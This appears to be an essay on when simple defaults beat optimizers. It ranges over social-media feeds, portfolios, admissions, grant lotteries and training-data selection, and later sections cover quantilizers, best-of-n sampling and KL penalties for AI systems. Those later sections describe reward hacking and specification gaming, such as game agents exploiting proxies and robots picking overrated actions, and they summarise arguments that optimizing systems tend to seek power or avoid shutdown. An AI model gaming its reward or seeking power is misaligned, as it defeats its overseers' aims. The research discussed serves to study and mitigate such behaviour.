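The legal objection in the United States is that ordering posts is expression, so a law about feeds restricts speech. NetChoice said SB 976 "gives the government more power over how legal speech is shared online". It also objected that the law takes over the role of parents and forces platforms to collect sensitive data from adults and minors. The objection about parents is weaker for the feed rules, which let a parent choose the ranked feed, but the one about data is serious because adults must go through age checks too, even those who don't want to change their feeds.

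Courts have not resolved whether ranking is expression. The court that denied Meta an injunction in California thought the company was unlikely to show that its feeds are expressive, but the New Mexico judge expected an order about ranking to violate the First Amendment. The settlement left the question unresolved because Meta agreed to the terms.

It may matter which part of the ranking a law removes. A decision to push down unreliable sources looks more like an editor's opinion than a prediction that someone will linger over a video does. Readers also have the most reason to miss that part of the ranking. In the 2020 experiment, Facebook's time-ordered feed had a larger share of untrustworthy content than its ranked feed.

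That result is a good argument against requiring pure time order, but a weaker one against banning profiling, because a platform can move an unreliable outlet down for everyone without any information about the reader. Article 38 appears to allow such a feed. Rosenblat would prefer to let users build their own ranking from topics and people they explicitly select, and she cites work in which the Knight-Georgetown Institute doesn't consider time order the best alternative. A user-built ranking would follow stated preferences, but only for those who set it up.

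For adults, the Amsterdam court justified the option of an unranked feed on the grounds of freedom of choice in gathering information. That argument doesn't depend on the unranked feed being better. Laws that set the default feed for minors need more support, because they replace the teenager's judgment with somebody else's.

Part of that support comes from evidence that teenagers find it harder to act on the goals they hold on reflection. An internal Meta presentation that the New Mexico court cites described teenagers as driven by emotion, novelty and reward, without a mature frontal cortex to impose limits. Another reported that 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed behavior associated with problematic use in a given week. If teenagers do find it harder to act on those goals, their clicks are an especially poor guide to what they would want on reflection.

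Most of the evidence of harm in the New Mexico case concerns social media use in general. For example, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. Part of that gap may exist because unhappy students use social media more, and the comparison doesn't distinguish ranked feeds from unranked ones. The large feed experiments did compare the two, but they studied adults. Showing posts in chronological order for three months reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, so an unranked default could plausibly reduce heavy use among teenagers too, unless they moved to another app.

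New York's law could provide better evidence. From late January 2027, researchers could compare 17-year-olds there with 18-year-olds, who will keep the ranked feed. They would have to account for 17-year-olds whose parents consent to ranking, and for the ban on nighttime notifications, which starts the same day.

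## Fixed rules and random selection against optimizers outside social media

A default can beat an optimizer if the optimizer's estimates are too noisy or its target is wrong. Social media feeds mostly have the wrong-target problem, because platforms have plenty of data on clicks, but clicks may not be what people want. In investing, student admissions and research funding, noisy estimates are more often the problem.

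More data, or more cautious use of it, reduces errors caused by noise, so an optimizer with the right target should eventually outperform the default. If the target is wrong, more data only makes the system better at optimizing for the wrong thing.

### Equal shares in every asset

In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out the best way to divide money among risky assets for an investor who cares only about the average and the variance of the return. The investor has to supply each asset's expected return, volatility and correlation with every other asset. The default, called the 1/N rule, puts an equal share of the money into each of the N assets and requires none of these inputs.

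DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal shares with 14 optimizing rules on seven sets of monthly returns in *1/N* (2006), published in 2009 as *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*. None of the 14 rules was consistently better than equal shares. The table gives Sharpe ratios for Markowitz's original method on three of the datasets. A Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of the returns.

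| Assets | Optimized with hindsight | Equal shares | Optimized in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| International stock indexes | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| US stocks grouped by size and book value | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Optimizing does far better than equal shares when the formula can use the same returns it is judged on, so the target is fine. But an investor has to estimate the inputs from earlier returns, and optimizing then does worse than equal shares.

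DeMiguel and colleagues explain why with two assets that are really identical. Each has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. When two assets are equally volatile, the formula weights each one in proportion to its own estimated return minus the correlation times the other's:

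first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08

second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

The two numbers add up to 0.17, so the shares are 1.08 / 0.17 = 635% and −0.91 / 0.17 = −535%. For every $100, the investor buys $635 of the first asset and pays for it partly by borrowing and selling $535 of the second. The formula predicts a return of 14.4%. The true expected return is 8%, the same as with equal shares, but the volatility is about 26% instead of 20%.

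When scores are equally noisy, picking the top scorer is no worse than picking at random, as the analysis of the optimizer's curse showed. But a portfolio formula also sets how much to invest in each option, and here it makes large investments based on a difference that doesn't exist.

With ten years of data, the estimated gap between these two assets' returns is typically off by about 0.9 percentage points. Reducing that error to a tenth of a point would take 800 years of data, and even then the formula would put 112% in one asset and −12% in the other.

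More assets make the problem worse, because three assets require nine estimates and 25 require 350. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated, using figures typical of the US stock market, that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of history for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50, before it could be expected to beat equal shares. In practice, investors use 60 or 120 months.

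Most of the loss in performance comes from errors in the estimated returns, and correlations are easier to estimate. Some of the better rules in the comparison ignored expected returns, used correlations to reduce risk, and banned negative holdings. DeMiguel and colleagues concluded from simulations that optimizing should outperform equal shares when the history is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than equal shares. They say they intended equal shares as a benchmark, not a recommendation to investors.

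Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, replied that the fault lay in the inputs. Studies that favored equal shares had estimated expected returns from short, rolling samples, which often produced implausible numbers. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer samples, or simple but plausible assumptions, optimized portfolios usually beat equal shares on later data. In a 2025 restatement, Kritzman and colleagues add that preferring equal shares implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. That goes too far, because the information can be worth something and still be too noisy for a formula that treats every estimate as exact. (Two of the three work for an arm of the investment firm State Street, so they have a professional interest in the answer.)

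The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. If an investor assumed an 8% return for both assets in the example, the formula would put half the money in each. That assumption is also a default, but it replaces one noisy estimate instead of setting the whole portfolio. Later work is consistent with this. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimizing. Without that ability, equal weighting is still hard to beat, and a replication by Gelmini and Uberti (2024) is titled *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

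### Equal weights in a formula

Psychologists had found something similar in predictions about people. A university can predict how well applicants will do by combining their test scores, grades and other measures into one number. Regression chooses the weights that best fit past students' results. The default puts every measure on the same scale and adds them up.

The table gives the correlation between each approach's predictions and the actual outcomes, as reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). The regression weights were tested on people whose data had not been used to fit them.

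| Prediction | People | Measures | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes lists the second case twice because two groups of judges also tried to predict those grades, so there are three separate data sets. Equal weights won in two of them, and regression won in the third, which had by far the most people. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs at least 15 or 20 people per measure to beat equal weights, which fits the idea that noise is the problem.

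Equal weights also lose little accuracy when they are wrong. Suppose two unrelated measures, X and Y, matter in the ratio 1 to 2, so the ideal formula is X + 2Y. The equal-weight formula, X + Y, has a correlation of 0.95 with it. Getting the direction of each measure right matters much more, because wrongly subtracting Y would give a correlation of −0.32.

Somebody therefore still has to know which measures to include and whether a high score on each is good or bad. Dawes thinks experts are good at this and bad at combining the measures. In the third case, the admissions committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, although only 23 students had comparable ratings. Similarly, an investor who uses equal shares still has to choose which assets to include.

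Another reason Dawes gives for equal weights is that they can be used when the outcome of interest would take too long to measure. A graduate school would like to admit people who will do well over a whole career, but it would have to wait at least 20 years to fit a formula to that. It could fit one to first-year grades, which are a proxy. Equal weights don't require any outcome data, so the school can choose measures it thinks are related to a good career without tuning the formula to grades.

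Weights can also express values that people disagree about. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and city policymakers disagreed about how to weigh stopping an attacker against injuring that person or a bystander. Researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each of the three, then weighted the ratings equally. The bullet they identified stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. More data could not have settled how much each consideration should count, but equal weights were a compromise all sides could accept.

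### Drawing lots for research grants

Some research funders award part of their money by lottery. Reviewers first reject proposals below a quality threshold, and may choose a few outstanding ones for direct funding. The funder then draws lots among the rest until the money runs out. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy have both used such lotteries.

Suppose a funder can pay for 20 of 100 proposals. It funds the ten with the highest scores, rejects the bottom 60, and draws ten of the remaining 30 at random. If scores and true merit are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the correlation among those 30 is only about 0.2, because the highest- and lowest-scoring proposals are already gone.

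| How the funder picks 20 | Average merit, in SD above the average proposal |
|---|---|
| The 20 highest scores | 0.84 |
| Top ten, then a lottery among the next 30 | 0.74 |
| A lottery among all 100 | 0 |

A grant lottery gives up only a little merit if it is limited to proposals that reviewers place above a quality threshold. Without that threshold, it ignores everything the reviewers know. If noise is the only problem with the reviewers' scores, a lottery never selects better grants than the scores do, but it may still be worth using because it spares reviewers from arguing over small differences that are mostly noise.

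The lottery produces better grants only if reviewers' fine distinctions within the middle group reflect something other than merit, such as a preference for applicants from famous universities or ideas that are sure to work. In that case, reviewers are selecting partly for the wrong thing, and a random draw removes that bias within the middle group. It doesn't remove bias in deciding who clears the cutoff.

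### Choosing training data at random

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained language model on requests paired with good answers. These datasets can contain a million examples, so developers look for a smaller set that works as well. The default is to choose examples at random, but many methods instead score each example, for instance by how difficult it is for the model, and keep those with the highest scores.

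In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six such methods on two large collections and two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Each method chose 10,000 examples. The researchers also drew five random samples of the same size and compared the resulting models on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions.

That makes 24 comparisons, each between one method and five random samples. By average score, the method beat all five samples in five comparisons and lost to all five in ten. If the methods had been no different from one more random draw, each outcome would have happened about four times. So the wins look like luck, while the losses suggest that some methods were worse than random selection. None of the methods was significantly better than random selection.

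The main reason seems to be that the methods' proxies, though measured accurately enough, were poor guides to what makes good training data. One method, meant to find difficult requests, gave high scores to short texts and so picked instructions that averaged only 42 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Another favored long answers, many of them to simple requests.

Xia and colleagues note that the same methods had beaten random selection on smaller collections, usually from a single source. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the large collections, because a method that scores examples one at a time can pick a very narrow set. Stricter selection may also have contributed, since choosing 10,000 examples from a million keeps only the top 1%.

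Variety seems to matter. When Xia and colleagues sorted one collection into clusters of similar examples and picked high scorers from each, the worst method's average on Llama 3 rose from 47.6 to 52.5, still slightly below the 53.0 average of the five random samples.

The simple rule of choosing examples by length within each cluster gave Llama 3 average scores of 56.2 and 55.5 on the two collections, compared with 54.0 and 54.4 for the best random samples. For Qwen2, the rule was no better than random selection. Xia and colleagues tried length only after noticing that the collection with longer examples had given better results, so the gain might be smaller on new data.

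Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, compared random selection of training examples with selection by five difficulty scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection often matched or beat the scores. They then grouped the examples into clusters and measured how far each selected set departed from the full set's distribution. Random samples departed least, and the further a method's selection departed, the worse the model did, with correlations from −0.71 to −0.90.

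Pandia and colleagues used this to design a better optimizer, which made as many clusters as they wanted examples and took one from each. On the multiple-choice questions, it did about as well as random selection, which already covered the material. On a much more varied collection, it beat random selection and every other method when the selected set was small. Random selection thus lost its advantage once researchers worked out why it had done well.

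Mixing ranked and random selection can also work. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compares taking all the examples from the top of a ranking with taking half from the top and half at random. The half-random version did better in three of five instruction-tuning experiments and worse in the other two.

### Accurate predictions that add little

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used a Dropout Early Warning System that gave schools a score for each middle school student, based on more than 40 facts about the student and the school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the predictions were good. About 97% of the students the system labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labeled high-risk.

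It is less clear whether the predictions helped anyone. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk label. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12.

To test whether schools needed individual scores at all, they trained one model on everything and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. The system had labeled 11% of students high-risk, so they looked at the riskiest 11% according to each model. Of the students picked by individual score, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by school and district.

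Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters. Their test set had about 40,000 students, and each model would pick about 4,400 of them for extra help. If that help raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it produces about 220 more graduates whichever model picks the students.

The argument depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that help works for one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time. The individual scores find about 1,700 such students and the school scores about 1,400, so using them would add roughly 215 and 175 on-time graduates. But the students selected by the school scores had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues think they might respond better to help. Nobody can check this because Wisconsin kept no systematic record of what schools did in response to the scores, according to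 *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

The problem here was a slightly wrong target, rather than noisy estimates. The system predicted which students would fail to graduate, but the schools needed to know which ones they could help. More accurate predictions of who will fail to graduate are useful only if they change which students the schools conclude they can help.

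The school-based score is still a learned model, with fewer inputs, so it isn't a pure default either. Perdomo and colleagues suggest, though, that ranking districts by past performance might do nearly as well. The score also misses struggling students in good schools. About 10% of students were outside its high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. It works because Wisconsin's districts are so unequal that five schools out of more than 500 account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of somewhere like New York City.

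### When personalized ranking helps shoppers

Online shops rank products much as social media platforms rank posts, but for shops the evidence favors the optimizer. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov studied a large randomized experiment at an online retailer, where some shoppers saw products ranked by predictions about each shopper and others all saw the same bestseller list. Personalization led people to search and buy more.

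Shoppers who search and buy more may not be better off, just as people who scroll more may not be. Donnelly and colleagues therefore used a model of shoppers' choices to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays. Personalized ranking raised it substantially, even though the retailer's algorithm also gave some weight to profit. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) report in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that the gains were uneven across shoppers.

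Consumer surplus in such a model is still a revealed preference, so it can't show whether people were glad of what they bought. A second experiment, reported in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024), offers some evidence on that. It followed 9 million customers of Wayfair, the furniture retailer where Zuber works, for two years. Customers who saw personalized rankings were 10% less likely to return a purchase than those who saw bestsellers, and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same product category. People decide whether to return a sofa after living with it, so that decision comes closer to a reflective goal than the original choice does.

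A purchase is also more considered than a click. It costs money, it often follows a comparison of several products, and the buyer has to live with the result. A retailer that predicts purchases is therefore predicting something fairly close to what its customers want, and it has a lot of data to learn from. Purchases reflect what customers want less closely when people buy on impulse or buy things they would like to stop buying, such as cigarettes.

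Neither experiment tested a shop with unranked products. A bestseller list is a default in that it isn't tuned to the individual shopper, but it still uses what millions of other people bought. The results show that personalized predictions can do better than a bestseller list, and a random order would presumably have done worse than both.

The result also depends on what the retailer optimizes. Dubé and Misra (2017), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, used pricing experiments with a large digital firm to estimate the most profitable price for each customer. Under these personalized prices, more than 60% of customers would pay less than the most profitable single price. But total consumer surplus would be 23% lower than under that single price, and 47% lower than under the firm's original, unoptimized price. The estimates were good enough to raise profits, so the harm to customers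 came from choosing profit as the objective.

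## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better options

Like a grant lottery with a quality threshold, a quantilizer uses scores to drop the weaker options and then draws at random from the rest. It can do this with any kind of action and any reference policy. (In the grant lottery, the reference policy is uniform, meaning that every proposal is equally likely.)

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market without accounting for whether it causes a crash.

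A quantilizer needs a reference policy, a proxy score for every action, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The procedure is:

1. Rank the actions by proxy score, highest first.
2. Go down the list, adding up each action's probability under the reference policy, until the total reaches q. If the last action would push the total past q, count only the part that fits.
3. Draw one action from those counted, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

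A 0.1-quantilizer therefore picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of what the reference policy does. That tenth is a share of the probability, not of the number of actions, so an action that the reference policy hardly ever takes makes up very little of it. When q is 1, the quantilizer is just the reference policy. As q approaches 0, it ends up always taking the highest-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes.

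The table applies this to Gans's example with three outputs. The proxy scores a bad answer highest, and the default produces that answer 2% of the time.

| q | Chance of the bad answer | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the default) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

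At q = 0.5, the quantilizer never gives the mediocre second answer and nearly always gives the good first one. The best value of q is 0.51, which is just large enough to include all of the first answer's probability. When q is below about 0.064, the quantilizer does worse than the default. The proxy score again doesn't show this, because it keeps rising as q falls.

### A limit on hidden costs

Suppose each action does some amount of harm that the proxy leaves out, and that this amount is never negative. If an action falls entirely within the top q fraction of the reference policy's choices, as ranked by the proxy, the quantilizer takes it 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. This density ratio is lower if the action falls only partly within that fraction, and zero if it falls outside. So no action's density ratio exceeds 1/q.

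The average cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. Each term in that sum is at most 1/q times what it was under the reference policy, so

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the reference policy

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know what the harms are or which actions cause them. If the reference policy causes a disaster one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer causes it at most one time in 10,000, no matter how highly it scores on the proxy.

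*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples, whereas someone who optimized as hard as possible might end up choosing from only bad ones.

The limit applies to each draw, so the total risk grows with the number of draws. With 10,000 draws a day, the reference policy in the disaster example would cause one disaster every hundred days on average, and the 0.01-quantilizer could cause one a day.

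Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee gets a higher average proxy score. A policy with this guarantee keeps the average cost within 1/q times the reference policy's for every possible non-negative cost, including one that falls entirely on a single action. It therefore can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. The quantilizer gets the highest average score within these limits because it gives the top-scoring action as much probability as its limit allows, then does the same for the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

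The proof depends on guarding against every possible cost. That makes sense for a designer who has no idea which actions are harmful, but one who knows more can do better. In Gans's example, a developer who had discovered that the third answer was bad could remove it and always give the first, achieving a true value of 0.9. That policy also keeps every density ratio below 2.1.

A quantilizer satisfices, meaning it settles for a good enough action instead of the best one. A common objection to satisficing is that an AI told only to reach some target might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would be very good at reaching it. A quantilizer would build one at most 1/q times as often as its reference policy would, so it would rarely do so if the reference policy imitates what people ordinarily do.

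### Best-of-n sampling

A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to list and rank, so developers often use best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* as one of the most widely used ways to align a model's answers without further training. Developers can change the scoring whenever their aims change, without changing the model.

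Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. The system can only choose an answer it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given answer at least once in n tries is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one. Best-of-n therefore makes no answer more than n times as likely as a single draw would, so it can increase the average hidden harm by at most a factor of n.

A 1/n-quantilizer has the same cap as best-of-n but picks high-scoring answers more reliably. With 100 draws, best-of-n picks an answer from the top 1% about 63% of the time and one from below the top 2% about 13% of the time. A 0.01-quantilizer always picks from the top 1%. In Gans's example, the average true value is 0.844 for best-of-4 and 0.86 for a 0.25-quantilizer. A developer can get closer to a 0.01-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers instead of 100 and choosing at random among the ten with the highest scores, which takes ten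 times as much computation.

Best-of-n also optimizes harder as it uses more compute. Huang and colleagues prove that if the reward model has errors, too large an n can make the answers worse. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose and then fell as n grew, while their reward scores kept rising. Their alternative penalizes the average density ratio, and its accuracy didn't fall with more samples. A quantilizer with a fixed q shares this advantage, because extra samples only bring it closer to the exact quantilizer for that q.

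No method can entirely make up for a poor reward model. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's quality by its typical error, ε, on answers from the reference policy (the square root of the average squared error). They compare each method with a better policy whose answers have an average density ratio of C. If C is at least 16, then for any method there is a case in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

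¼ × ε × √C

If the typical error is 0.1 and C is 100, the worst-case shortfall is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An actual reward model may do much better.

### How to choose q

*Embedded Agency* describes the setting that controls a quantilizer's risk as a knob that seems to improve performance as the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In principle, the designer can work out where to stop. If the average hidden cost under the reference policy is k, the quantilizer's average true value is at least

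average proxy score at q − k/q

and the designer can pick the q that makes this as large as possible. In Gans's example, the proxy overrates only the third answer, by 0.24, so k is 0.02 × 0.24 = 0.0048. The formula then picks q = 0.51, which really is the best choice. It guarantees a value of only 0.61 there, compared with an actual 0.88, because the common answers are better than their scores.

Finding k is the hard part. Suppose a developer checks twenty answers from the default and, as is likely, never sees the third. If they conclude that k is zero and follow the formula, they will make q as small as possible and get a true value of 0.4.

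A cautious developer would ask how large k could be if the twenty checks turned up nothing. With 95% confidence, the proxy overrates no more than 14% of the default's answers, and it can't overrate any of them by more than 0.64. So k could be as high as 0.089, and the formula then gives q = 1, the default. Thirty clean checks would justify q = 0.51. For a one-in-a-million disaster, the developer would need millions of checks.

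*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some hope that developers can find a good setting by trial. It finds that as selection gets stronger, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because the reward changes direction at most once, a developer can find the peak by comparing a few settings, but only if they can measure the true reward and not just the proxy.

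There may also be no good q. A large q includes too many mediocre actions, while a small q may leave only actions that the proxy overrates. If every high-scoring action is harmful, no q in between helps, and the designer needs a different proxy.

Another design chooses at random among all actions whose scores are within a set margin of the highest. This avoids mediocre actions but removes the fixed cap on density ratios. With a margin of 0.01 in Gans's example, only the third answer qualifies, so its density ratio is 50.

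### When the proxy also misses benefits

The limit on hidden costs assumes that the proxy leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers the case where it leaves out benefits too. In Carey's model, an action's true value is its proxy score plus a missing part that can be positive or negative. The reference policy comes from human demonstrations. The designer knows only that the missing part averages at least −k under that policy, on the reasoning that a good teacher demonstrates whatever the instructions omit. The table shows which policy has the best worst-case guarantee under these assumptions.

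| What the designer knows about the missing part | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It can be extremely bad, but its benefits have a ceiling | A quantilizer |
| It can be extremely good, but its harms have a limit | The maximizer or the reference policy, depending on the numbers |
| It can be extremely good or extremely bad | The reference policy, followed exactly |

A quantilizer has no guarantee in the last case because it can drop actions whose hidden benefits offset the harm from others. Suppose the reference policy takes actions X and Y equally often, and the missing part is +1,000 for X and −1,000 for Y, so it averages zero under that policy. If Y has the higher proxy score, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes Y and loses 1,000 every time, even though its density ratios never exceed 2.

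In the middle case, a rare action with an enormous hidden benefit could offset a loss on every other action. A quantilizer that excluded the rare action would suffer the full loss. A maximizer might suffer it too, but it would get the top score.

Taylor had already found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. This might be true of actions with large, unforeseeable consequences that cancel out on average. For a narrow task such as answering a factual question, it seems more reasonable to assume that hidden benefits have a fairly low ceiling. If the ceiling is c, the guaranteed value falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q, so even a modest ceiling reduces it substantially when q is small.

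### Long sequences of decisions

Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the system makes one decision after another, because harmless actions can add up to a harmful plan.

Suppose a system decides every hour whether to open a dam's gate. The reference policy opens it with probability one half each hour, independently of the other hours. The proxy is the power generated, which goes up with every hour the gate is open. If the gate is open for all 24 hours of a day, the valley floods. Under the reference policy, this happens on one day in 16.8 million.

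If the system quantilizes each hour separately with q = 0.5, it opens the gate every hour and floods the valley every day. No single decision has a density ratio above 2, but the ratios multiply over 24 hours, so the day's plan has a ratio of 2^24.

The system could instead quantilize whole days by drawing from the best-scoring half of the plans the reference policy might produce. The flood's probability then only doubles, to one day in 8.4 million. The gate is open for 13.9 hours on average, up from 12 under the reference policy. With q = 0.001, it is open for about 20 hours, and the valley floods on one day in 17,000.

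Making the hourly decisions more cautious is a poor substitute. To keep the whole day's density ratio at 2, q would have to be about 0.97 for each hour, and the gate would then be open for only 12.4 hours on average.

If the hidden harm in each hour doesn't depend on what happens in the other hours, quantilizing hour by hour still keeps the total harm to at most 1/q times the reference policy's. The method fails when the harm comes from a combination of actions, and a designer who doesn't know what the harms are can't easily rule that out.

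One extension covers the ground between these two cases. It assumes that the hidden harm depends only on the state the system is in, and it limits how much more often the system visits each state than the reference policy does. The system chooses the policy that maximizes

average proxy reward − η × (largest visit ratio of any state)

where η is the average hidden penalty under the reference policy. This is the same trade-off as in the formula for choosing q, with the visit ratio in place of 1/q. For the dam, the state would have to include how many hours in a row the gate has been open. The extension would then limit floods, but also harmless rare events such as 20 open hours in a row, because the designer hasn't said which states are bad. If the system knows how its actions change the state, it can compute the policy efficiently, with linear programming.

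*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes an alternative to quantilizing. The user sets a target range for one or more measures, say 14 to 16 open hours, and the algorithm looks for a policy whose expected total falls within it. Before each step, the algorithm gives every available action its own target range, shifting and shrinking the range as needed to keep it achievable. This avoids pushing any measure to its maximum. But some policies that meet the target may be harmful, so the designer would still need a safety criterion for choosing among them.

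### Power and safety

If the best solutions are very rare under the reference policy, a quantilizer must use a small q to find them, and a small q weakens the limit on harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes this argument about a quantilizer whose reference policy is a language model prompted to write as a good and capable person would. A single draw from this model is about as safe as such a person, but is very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry.

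Suppose one answer in a million solves the problem. The system has to draw about a million answers on average to find one, and the density ratio can also reach a million. A disaster that happens one time in a billion under the reference policy could then happen one time in a thousand. The post adds that very unusual answers may no longer resemble a person's, and might resemble those of a deceptive AI. It concludes that quantilizing doesn't seem to offer much advantage over using the language model directly.

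A commenter replied that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a system that doesn't start from a language model, not safer than the language model itself, in cases where the model's answers are safe and the task needs little filtering. That seems right, and it limits quantilizers to tasks where the top tenth or hundredth of ordinary attempts is good enough. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the filtered answers to reduce the computation needed.

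Another objection is that harmful plans may be common among high-scoring ones. If 1% of the reference policy's plans are harmful and those plans score highest, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks a harmful plan, even though the limit on hidden costs still holds.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers quantilizers with a uniform reference policy. Roughly, if most outcomes a system could reach require it to gain resources or avoid being switched off, then for most goals, most of the highest-scoring outcomes will require this too. A random draw from the top outcomes is then likely to involve seeking power. This argument is much weaker if the reference policy is based on what people do, since people rarely try to seize resources on a large scale.

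### Experiments with games and robots

Carey tested quantilizers on three video games, each with a proxy that a maximizer could exploit:

- In *Mountain Car*, a car has to get over a hill quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going on to the finish line.
- In *Hopper*, a one-legged figure has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over.
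- In *Video Pinball*, the proxy is the game's score, but the designer dislikes one trick for raising it. The maximizer used the trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely.

For each game, Carey ranked recordings of human play by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate the highest-scoring fraction. Another network, trained to imitate all the recordings, served as the default.

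The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximizer in all three games. In *Hopper*, the 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with a larger q were not. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gives a guarantee only for *Video Pinball*, because the missing part can't be positive there.

The amount of data may explain some of this. Carey had 3,835 recordings for *Hopper*, 901 for *Mountain Car* and 380 for *Video Pinball*, so the best 1% is about 38 recordings in *Hopper* but only about four in *Video Pinball*. Four games are very few to learn from, and a network that imitates them badly isn't really a quantilizer, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

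*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested best-of-n sampling, a method related to quantilization, on models that control robots. Each candidate action was scored for safety and for progress on the task. As the number of candidates grew, the highest-scoring action was more often one that the scoring had overrated.

The researchers then kept 75 candidates but used soft selection, which gives higher-scoring actions a higher probability without always taking the top one. With no selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better soft-selection settings raised this by eight or nine percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain.

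*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the selection rule but subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers whose scores are uncertain. Like the Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse, this puts the least reliable scores at a disadvantage. Unlike a quantilizer, it depends on recognizing which scores are unreliable, and it doesn't limit how often the system can choose an answer it doesn't recognize as overrated.

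## KL penalties: keeping a trained model close to a reference policy

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling have to draw and score many answers to every request. Developers can instead train the model to give high-scoring answers, so that one draw is enough. A KL penalty then limits how far training moves the model from its reference policy.

### The objective and its solution

With a KL penalty, the developer looks for the policy π that maximizes

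average proxy score under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. With no penalty and a single top-scoring answer, the best policy would give that answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that nobody would want this even if the score were perfect. A model asked for a story, for example, would always write the same one.

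The penalized objective has an exact solution, which takes four steps to derive. Write r(x) for the proxy score of answer x.

1. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(x) / π₀(x)) under π, so the objective is the average under π of r(x) − β × ln(π(x) / π₀(x)).
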